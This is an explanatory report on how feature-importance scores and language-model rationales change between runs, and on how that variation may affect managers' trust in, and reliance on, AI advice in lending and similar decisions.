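# Whether AI explanations that change between runs lead decision-makers in organisations to trust too much or too little

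## Trust, reliance and what makes an explanation reliable

Banks, employers and purchasing departments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise their decision-makers, and many of these systems give reasons for their advice. The reasons can change while the advice stays the same. Suppose a lending manager enters a loan application and the system recommends refusing it, giving the applicant's existing debt as the main reason. Ten minutes later, she enters the same application again. The system still recommends refusal, but the main reason it gives is now that the applicant has held their current job for only four months. She might conclude that the advice is unreliable and approve the loan, or she might feel reassured because two separate reasons support refusal.

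In this case the recommendation was "refuse" both times, but the explanation changed. Explanations are usually either feature-importance explanations or rationales. A feature-importance explanation scores how much each input, such as income or debt, contributed to the system's output. A rationale is a written explanation from a language model, an AI system that produces text. Both can change between runs (a run is one execution of the system on a given case), because some scoring methods use random samples and language models usually choose their words partly by chance.

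An AI system can also give a correct recommendation with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice, cites work by Morrison and colleagues on both cases. In lending, for example, a system may rightly advise refusing an applicant but cite a default that belongs to someone else of the same name. It may also list the applicant's debts accurately and still recommend the wrong decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisors on personal and moral questions, also treats agreement with an advisor's decision as separate from agreement with its reasoning. It cites earlier evidence that people examine the reasoning less closely when they already agree with the conclusion. If the same is true in lending, a manager who already meant to refuse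 a loan may never notice that the system's reason has changed.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the system's recommendation. A 2022 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, takes this distinction from the automation researchers Lee and See and uses it to warn that a questionnaire about attitudes may be the wrong way to find out how people behave.

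People's ratings of a system can differ from how they use it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. A manager who is short of time may accept advice from a system she rates poorly, and one who knows an applicant's business may overrule a system she rates highly. Trust also concerns the system as a whole, whereas a manager accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time.

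*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a loose connection between how much people trusted an AI and how much they relied on it. In the experiment, 298 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system offered a prediction for every student and got 4 of the 15 wrong. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between their trust scores and how often their final answers matched the AI's was 0.25, so trust scores accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust, but their reliance was no different.

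Coincidence explains part of the gap. As Spillner and colleagues point out, someone whose own hunches usually match the AI's will score high on agreement without deferring to it. That person may even think poorly of the system.

Other evidence mostly points the same way, though some of it is hard to interpret. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour in several of the experiments it covered, and noted that most researchers use self-reports anyway. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed only six studies, and researchers deliberately introduced AI errors in just one of them. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell after the errors and reliance fell by less. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported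 fact-checking, reports a positive correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups listed, one of which can't be distinguished from zero. This can happen when groups that trust the AI more also follow its advice more, even though the more trusting people within each group follow it less. However, two of the three groups have the same coefficient and p-value, which may be a reporting error, so the result deserves little weight.

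If trust ratings fall when explanations vary, that would not by itself show that people had begun to reject good advice. Showing that would require counting how often they reject it in their actual decisions.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) turns both into shares:

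- overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

The two measures have different denominators, so a person can do badly on both at once. The experimenter also has to know the right answer to every case, so Spillner and colleagues used records of students whose outcomes were already known.

A final answer that matches the advice does not prove that the advice had any effect, because the manager may have decided to refuse before she looked at the screen. Many experimenters therefore record the person's own answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order and 4 showed the advice at once (some papers did both). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the possible outcomes on a yes/no question when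 the first answer and the advice differ. If the person was right and the advice wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is a form of underreliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, experimenters cannot infer reliance.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) accordingly counts only the disagreements. Research teams that choose differently here could observe the same person and publish very different rates of overreliance. Suppose a manager sees 20 wrong recommendations. On 8 of them she had already made the same mistake, and she keeps her answer. On the other 12 she had the right answer, but she switches to the AI's answer on 4. If every wrong recommendation counts, she accepted 12 of 20 (the 8 shared mistakes plus the 4 switches),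 so her overreliance is 60%. If only disagreements count, she switched on 4 of 12, or 33%.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance differently, as accepting a larger share of all recommendations than the share that is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a benchmark that makes the best possible use of the information in both the person's own prediction and the AI's. For numerical judgements, such as what to bid for a machine, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* describes "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's. A buyer who starts at £100,000, sees advice of £120,000 and settles on £115,000 has moved three-quarters of the way.

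Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may change how much they rely on it. Spillner and colleagues tested both orders and found more overreliance among participants who answered first. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance when people answered first than when they saw the advice and an explanation at once. A bank whose managers see the advice immediately therefore cannot assume that reliance rates from an experiment where people answered first will apply to them.

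The available experiments also provide less evidence about people rejecting good advice than about people accepting bad advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 papers measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches how often the system is right. It too can be measured as an attitude (trust) or a behaviour (reliance). In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured the attitude. They asked 418 people to rate how much they trusted an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions, then compared the ratings with the system's accuracy on the same images.

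In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a language model that argued for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Lenders get such feedback late, if at all, because a loan can take years to go bad and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A manager may therefore have little besides the explanation to judge the system by.

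### What a shift in reliance does to decisions

Accepting more advice can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on how good the advice is. Suppose a manager receives 100 recommendations on yes/no loan applications, 80 of them right. She accepts 90% of the right ones, which gives 72 correct decisions. She also accepts 60% of the 20 wrong ones and rejects the other 8, which adds 8 correct decisions for a total of 80, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation.

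When the system begins to show an explanation, she accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 75% of the wrong ones. Her underreliance falls from 10% to 5%, but her overreliance rises from 60% to 75%, and she now makes 81 correct decisions in total. If only 60 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same shift would have lowered her total from 70 to 67.

| Right recommendations (of 100) | Explanation shown | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
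|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| 80 | Yes | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| 60 | No | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| 60 | Yes | 57 | 10 | 67 |

The percentages are invented, but the same calculation applies to any such shift. In this example, the explanation adds correct decisions in 5% of the cases where the recommendation is right and removes them in 15% of the cases where it is wrong. It therefore improves decisions overall only if right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, which means the system must be right more than 75% of the time.

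With the 80-right system the manager made one more correct decision, yet she had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Before the explanation her acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations stood 30 points apart; afterwards the difference was 20. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula that helps to separate the two effects. If a person accepts a share *A* of the recommendations with no ability to tell right from wrong, and a share *p* of them is right, the expected share of correct decisions is

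*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

The manager accepted 84 of the 100 recommendations without the explanation and 91 with it. Accepting at random at those rates would have given her about 70 and 75 correct decisions. Her judgement about which ones to accept therefore added roughly 10 correct decisions without the explanation but only 6 with it. She still made more correct decisions with the explanation because she accepted more recommendations from a system that was usually right.

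In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive text, which *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) re-examined, the AI was right 87% of the time, against 51% for people working alone. Explanations and other added information led participants to accept more of the AI's predictions, whether correct or not, and their accuracy rose. The improvement seems to have come from relying more on a more accurate system, which an organisation that looked only at accuracy could mistake for better judgement by its staff. It would discover the mistake when the system met cases it handled less well.

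In the loan example, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision because the only choices are to approve or refuse. A purchasing manager with five possible suppliers can reject a bad recommendation and still pick another bad supplier, in which case the totals in the table are too favourable. The count also gives every mistake the same weight, although an unpaid loan may hurt a bank far more than turning away a good customer.

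### Four properties of an explanation

People who call an explanation reliable may mean any of several things, and the lending manager has seen only one of them fail. That one is run-to-run stability, which is how closely explanations agree when the same case is run again with nothing changed. Anyone with access to the system can check it by repeating the run and comparing the reasons.

Robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes in small, irrelevant ways, such as rounding an income of £31,980 to £32,000. Ventura and colleagues showed some of their participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction and the cues beside it, even though the skin lesion was the same. A system that fails in this way is still stable if it always returns the same explanation for the same unaltered photograph.

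Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation names the factors that drove the output. A manager cannot judge this by reading the explanation, however sensible it sounds. A technician can partly test it by changing the factor that the explanation names and checking whether the recommendation changes.

An explanation is correct if its stated reasons are true and are good grounds for the decision. This depends more on the applicant than on the model. An explanation can also be incorrect when the recommendation is right, because a model can give a false reason for a sound recommendation.

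A lending system that refuses people because of their postcode could print "existing debt too high for income" beside every refusal. The explanation would be stable. It would also be robust, because small changes to a refused application would not alter the explanation as long as the application was still refused. But it would be unfaithful, because debt played no part in the decision, even when the applicant did have too much debt and the sentence was true. A manager who ran a refused application twice would see the same explanation both times and would not learn that the postcode was the reason.

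An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. If a clerk typed an income of £3,200 instead of £32,000 and the model refused the loan because of it, "income too low" gives the real reason for the refusal but is wrong about the applicant's income. Faithful explanations can also be unstable. When the manager got two different reasons, the debt and the short time in the job may both have counted against the applicant, with each run mentioning only one of them.

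## Why feature-importance explanations change between runs

Lenders often compute feature-importance explanations with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides a model's output for one applicant among the inputs, giving each input a score. The exact calculation usually takes too long, so the software estimates the scores from random samples. These estimates can differ between runs even when the model and the application are the same.

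### How SHAP scores a loan application

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for other people.

Suppose a credit model has only two inputs, existing debt and time in the current job. It puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.70, against an average of 0.20, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 between the two inputs. Given only the applicant's debt, the model would put the risk at 0.42. Debt therefore adds 0.22 when it comes first, and the short time in the job adds the remaining 0.28. If the job comes first, the risk rises to 0.38, so the job adds 0.18 and debt adds 0.32. The two orders give different answers because debt raises this model's output by more when the applicant has recently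 changed jobs. SHAP takes the average, which is 0.27 for debt and 0.23 for the job, so the manager's screen lists debt first.

For a model with *d* inputs, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here S is a group of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

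Each input is either in a group or out of it, so *d* inputs can form 2^d groups, which is 4 groups for 2 inputs and 65,536 for 16.

Most credit models can't produce an output when an input is blank. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library fills the gap with values from a background dataset, usually records of other people. To find the output for debt alone, it keeps the applicant's debt, takes the time in the job from a background record and runs the model. It does this for every background record and averages the results. With 16 inputs and 100 background records, an exact calculation for one loan application would require about 6.5 million model outputs. ModelOriented, which publishes a version of the method for the R programming language, advises against exact calculation for models with more than 10 inputs.

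Kernel SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee designed to work with any model, saves time by testing only some of the groups of features and estimating the scores by regression. Users also save time by supplying a small background sample. Random selection of either the groups or the background records can therefore change the scores between runs.

Suppose the manager's second run uses a background sample with more heavy borrowers and fewer people who have recently changed jobs:

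| What the model has to go on | Risk, first sample | Risk, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debt only | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Time in job only | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Both inputs | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **SHAP score for debt** | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| **SHAP score for time in job** | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The main reason for refusal is now the applicant's short time in the job. The recommendation stays the same because the model doesn't use background records when it assesses the complete application.

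Some feature-importance explanations don't change between runs. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP score is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, so no sampling is necessary. Alibi's documentation, which covers another explanation library, recommends such specialised calculations wherever the type of model allows them. A technician can also make Kernel SHAP repeatable by fixing the background records and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The manager would then see the same explanation every time, although another seed might have put a different reason first.

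### How often the top reasons change

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these random choices matter. It defines explanation multiplicity as the existence of several valid but substantially different explanations for the same decision. The formal definition fixes the data, prediction task, case, type of model and explanation method, and varies only the random choices.

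That definition includes cases where the model is retrained between runs, so it is broader than run-to-run instability. To separate the causes, Hwang and colleagues used one seed to train the model and another for SHAP. Changing only the SHAP seed reproduces the manager's situation, in which the explanation is run twice for the same model and application. Changing only the model seed shows what can happen when a bank retrains its model on the same data.

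The study used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 inputs), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 inputs), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey, 8 inputs) and Diabetes (392 patients, 8 inputs). The researchers trained five models on each dataset: a decision tree, two models that combine many trees (a random forest and XGBoost), and two neural networks (a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer). They explained each model's prediction for each test case five times, normally with 100 background records, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

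For the FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background records, the leading factor changed this often:

| Dataset | Test cases | Pairs of runs with different leading factors | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

A manager who ran the same application twice would rarely see a different main reason with the German Credit model, but would see one more than 40% of the time with the Give Me Some Credit model. These figures come from a neural network. Hwang and colleagues found that neural networks generally varied more than tree-based models, so the rate may be lower at a bank that uses trees.

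Many systems show several reasons, so Hwang and colleagues also compared top-three lists using the Jaccard distance. For two lists A and B, it is

1 − (number of factors in both lists ÷ number of different factors in the two lists together).

Suppose one run lists debt, income and time in job, and another lists savings, loan size and payment history. The lists share none of the six factors, so the distance between them is 1. If the second run lists debt, income and savings instead, the lists share two of four factors and the distance is 0.5. Identical lists have a distance of 0 even if the order differs, so this measure would not detect a swap between the first and second reasons.

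For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top-three lists differed in 49% of comparisons. On German Credit, the top-two lists differed in 14.3% of comparisons and the top-five lists, which have more entries that can change, in 45.7%. Both German Credit figures are averages over four ways of choosing background records.

A technician who compares the scores may barely notice the change. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the scores. In the two-input example, both scores moved by 0.04, so the distance is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.06. That looks small, but the manager saw a new main reason because a tiny change can reverse the order of two factors with nearly equal scores.

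Hwang and colleagues set the threshold for a large Euclidean distance between two explanations at the distance there would be if each divided a total score of 0.4 randomly among the inputs. With at least 100 background records, no more than about 0.2% of comparisons between the neural networks' explanations exceeded this threshold on any of the four datasets. But the threshold is lenient. For the Give Me Some Credit dataset it is about 0.12, and explanations whose scores are all small can hardly differ by that much.

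### Where the variation comes from

Larger background samples reduced the variation. For the FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-three lists differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and 19% with 1,600. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger samples gave steadier scores and rankings.

Hwang and colleagues also used all the training records as the background on the two smaller datasets. On Diabetes, where Kernel SHAP could test all 256 groups of inputs, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, it tested only 1,024 of the 65,536 groups, and the neural networks' top-three lists still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons under three of the four ways of choosing the background. These results fit the mechanism, because using every record removes the randomness in the background sample but not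 in the choice of groups.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the German Credit and Diabetes datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. German Credit and Diabetes are much smaller, and a model trained on few records may depend more on chance. But the four datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers caution that their comparison doesn't show that size is the cause.

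### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

A manager might expect shifting reasons only in borderline cases. One German Credit applicant is a counterexample. The FT-Transformer put the probability that this person was a bad credit risk at 0.94, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top-three list:

| Factor | Range of ranks over five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|
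| Savings | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 1–5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 |

This applicant was unusual. The median German Credit applicant had three factors that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues then compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Top-three lists could change for confident predictions too. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model produced rankings that varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones. This may be because the factors behind these confident predictions have small, similar scores, so slight changes can reorder them. A manager therefore can't infer from a high probability that the listed reasons would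 stay the same in another run.

### Steadier explanations can be further from the full data

A technician can summarise the training data with K-Means instead of drawing background records at random. K-Means sorts similar records into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. The SHAP documentation suggests this approach for larger problems. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, explanations changed little between runs when the backgrounds came from K-Means.

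Hwang and colleagues warn that explanations that vary less between runs aren't necessarily more accurate. On the Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit datasets, they compared explanations based on 100 background records with a reference that used all the training records. In many of these comparisons, K-Means explanations varied less than those from the other sampling methods but were further from the reference.

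Replacing a cluster of borrowers with their average can distort the cluster's average risk. Suppose four borrowers in one cluster have missed 0, 0, 0 and 4 payments, and the model assigns a risk of 0.1 to anyone with fewer than two missed payments and 0.9 to everyone else. The average risk of the four is 0.3. K-Means replaces them with one average borrower who has missed one payment, and the model gives that borrower a risk of 0.1. Every run that finds this cluster will understate its average risk in the same way.

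The reference is also only the best available estimate on the full data, and for the neural networks, some of the distance from it may have a cause other than the background method. On Give Me Some Credit, the FT-Transformer outputs reconstructed from the sampled and reference explanations differed by as much as 0.22, although both should have explained the same output. Despite these limits, the finding is a reason not to choose a background method on run-to-run stability alone.

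### Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs

When a bank retrains its credit model, an applicant's explanation may change because the new model uses the inputs differently. Model multiplicity means that many models perform about equally well but differ in their individual predictions or other properties. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) attributes it partly to developers' choices, such as which data and inputs to use, and partly to randomness in training.

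In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. All the models were about 79.5% accurate. The most important input kept its rank across the models, but mid-ranked inputs changed position. Lin and Wang added up the importance scores over all accounts, so their results don't show how often the main reason for an individual customer's prediction changed.

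Differences can be larger when the models are of different types. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models that predict how goods will travel. Rankings of all 47 inputs had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between model types, largely because the same inputs barely mattered in each. The lists of the top five inputs had an average Jaccard similarity (1 minus the distance) of only 0.44. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which covers the use of these methods in business research, examined the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. It includes a case in which an input ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another that was almost equally accurate.

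Correlated inputs make such reversals more likely. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model can predict well by relying on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives an example in which retraining a credit model 20 times can make income the top factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, also give a short proof that no ranking method can avoid the problem. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. If the bank replaces one with the other, the ranking method must either change its ranking, be wrong about one of the models, or rank the two factors as tied. The proof applies whenever two such models exist, but it doesn't establish how often lenders have them.

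SHAP's sampling can change its scores, so a change after retraining doesn't prove that the new model works differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly warns against inferring different causal mechanisms from feature-importance scores. To attribute the change to retraining, a bank would first need to calculate SHAP scores for the old and new models using the same background records and random choices, then repeat the comparison with several other sets of records and choices.

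### Different explanation methods can disagree

The explanation may also change when a supplier switches from one method to another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most said explanations disagreed if the top factors, their order or their direction differed. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

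Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, more so on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on criminal-justice records, which have seven. For methods that rely on sampling, the team used either enough samples for the results to settle or far more than earlier work recommended. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

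Feature-importance methods can all be faithful to the same model and still give different answers, because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each £1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes £10,000, which is also the average debt. SHAP gives debt a score of 0 because the applicant's debt equals the average. The gradient method, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes, gives 0.02 per £1,000. A third method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives 0.20. A manager who reads each result as "how important debt was" could conclude that debt was irrelevant or that it was the main reason for the risk score.

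Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who build or study such models and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

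## Why a language model gives different reasons for the same recommendation

SHAP software calculates its scores from outside the model, and they vary because it uses random samples. A rationale varies because the language model writes it one small piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece partly by chance.

### How chance changes a rationale

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model reads the prompt (its instructions and the details of the case) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The same prompt can therefore produce different results in different runs, as Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs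 of Large Language Models*.

Suppose a lender's system has written "Refuse. The main reason is the applicant's" and must now add a word. Treating each word as one token, the probabilities might be:

| Next word | Likely reason | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existing | existing debt | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| short | short time in job | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0 |
| low | low savings | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

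Suppose a model gives three possible words for its main reason probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. At temperature 1, the chance that two runs choose the same word is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², or about 0.37, so a manager who ran the model twice would see a different main reason nearly two-thirds of the time. If the model had earlier given "Refuse" a probability of 0.98 and "Approve" 0.02, the two runs would agree on the recommendation 96% of the time. The recommendation is more stable because almost all the probability is on one word, while the probability for the main reason is spread across several.

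Each new word also affects the words after it. Once the model has written "short", it will probably continue with "time in the current job" and may go on to discuss the applicant's employment history. One word sampled early can change the whole rationale, or make no real difference, as when one run cites "existing debt" and another "current borrowing".

Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draws favour the likeliest tokens. The model gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

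*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token every time.

A language model can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of leading models varied by up to 15% across identical runs under such settings.

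Rounding is one cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but if "existing" and "short" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which word ranks first, and the rest of the rationale follows from that word. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the difference doesn't come from the random draws. Providers also update their models and software, so the same request may go to a different system next month.

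### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Shergadwala, who works for the human-resources software company Workday, tested whether companies can rely on language models to check the output of other models. The checking model gives a verdict and a reason, much as a lending system gives a recommendation and an explanation.

The experiment used two HR applications. One turned notes about an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of DeepSeek R1 each wrote a document for each of 80 fictional employees, 320 in total. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

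The same four models then judged each document by answering yes/no questions about whether it followed its instructions, with a brief justification for every answer. A program could have answered some questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, but others called for an opinion, such as whether its tone was constructive. Each judge assessed each document 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 assessments.

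The verdicts hardly changed between runs. Average agreement ranged from 99.30% to 99.99% across the two applications and two kinds of question, and was slightly higher for questions of opinion. The main exception was the small model, whose agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined two conditions.

An organisation that runs this kind of check could easily misread the result, because some common measures correct for chance. Fleiss' kappa, for example, is

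(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

On one question, the judges' runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.523. When nearly every answer is "yes", the runs would agree almost every time by chance. If chance would give 99.6% agreement, an observed 99.8% gives a kappa of 0.002 ÷ 0.004, or 0.5.

To compare the reasons, Shergadwala used software that extracted the core of each justification (a number, a quoted phrase or a short assertion) and grouped the ones that matched. The score is

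reasoning stability = (runs in the largest group ÷ all runs) × 100.

Suppose a language model checks 20 times whether a review has at most 200 words, and answers "yes" every time. As its reason, it gives a count of 155 words in 7 runs, 160 in 5, 171 in 4 and 188 in the other 4. Verdict agreement is 100%, but reasoning stability is 35%, because the most common count appears in 7 of the 20 runs.

Only 43 of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 runs give the same count, so two runs picked at random match 23% of the time, not 35%. Scores like the 35% therefore aren't comparable with the SHAP percentages that are based on pairs of runs.

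Over the 90 runs, reasoning stability depended heavily on the question:

| What the judge checked | Application | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | Performance review | 19.4% |
| Statement keeps to its word limit | Career statement | 29.8% |
| Vision sounds action-oriented | Career statement | 35.2% |
| No absolute terms such as "always" | Performance review | 46.5% |
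| Tone is constructive | Performance review | 70.9% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | Career statement | 83.3% |
| At least two of the supplied project examples appear | Performance review | 95.9% |
| Section on growth areas opens with the required phrase | Performance review | 99.2% |

Reasons varied least when the judge could copy its evidence from the document, such as the name of a project, and most when it had to count words. Language models process tokens and have no built-in word counter, so a judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. Both counts are under the 200-word limit, so the verdict stays the same. Many words could be evidence of an action-oriented tone, so a judge might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. Shergadwala inferred these causes from the pattern of scores and did not test them separately.

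Variation is more worrying when the reasons contradict each other. If two runs give different counts for the same document, at least one of the reasons is false. But a statement can sound action-oriented because of both "transform" and "lead", so a run that cites one word and a run that cites the other can both be right.

The scores also depend on how similar two reasons must be to count as a match. Shergadwala's software represented each reason as a list of numbers and grouped only those that were very close together (a cosine distance of 0.05). The threshold had to be strict because such software represents "155" and "156" almost identically. But the same threshold could separate two assertions about tone that made the same point in different words. A looser threshold could only have raised the scores, so the 35% for action-oriented statements may partly reflect changes in wording. The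 score for the 200-word check also fell from 33% over 5 runs to 19% over all 90, since more runs give more opportunities for new word counts.

These models judged whether text followed writing instructions, rather than advising managers. No managers took part, and the study didn't check whether the verdicts were correct.

A study closer to the lending manager's situation comes from the bank BNY. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models match fictional clients with financial advisors and list the three client details that had most influenced the choice. In a preliminary test, the team sent the same case again and counted how many of the three positions had changed. When the models described the details in their own words, 93% of positions changed on average. When they had to choose from 18 fixed names, such as "age" or "annual income", 24%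 changed.

Much of the variation in the first version therefore probably came from paraphrase. Even 24% may overstate the change in substance, because swapping the first and second reasons counts as two changed positions even though the list still names the same factors.

### How whole texts can hide a changed reason

Wang and Wang found more consistency in finance and accounting. They ran three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) 50 times over 50 days, with different random seeds, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The tasks were classification, sentiment analysis, summarising, text generation and prediction.

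The models were most consistent on the simplest tasks. In one of these, identifying forward-looking statements in company documents, two of the models classified more than 92% of sentences the same way in all 50 runs. Results varied more when the models sorted statements from the US Federal Reserve into several categories, and the weaker models' forecasts of company earnings varied substantially. Newer models weren't always more consistent than older ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo varied less on the Federal Reserve statements than the more recent GPT-4o-mini.

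Wang and Wang found that summaries and written answers varied in length by 8–15% on average but kept nearly the same meaning, with an average similarity above 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. This seems inconsistent with Shergadwala's lowest scores, but the difference may arise because Wang and Wang compared whole texts, while Shergadwala compared only the core of the reason. For example, two loan rationales might describe the applicant's income, savings and debts in the same way and differ only in which one they call decisive. A comparison of whole texts would probably rate them as very similar, and Shergadwala's method would be more likely to detect the change.

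Wang and Wang also compared the models with human experts who had labelled the sentiment of financial news. The models were more consistent in over half of cases and the experts in fewer than 9%. This compares one model's repeated answers with answers from several people, so it doesn't show how often a single expert would change her mind.

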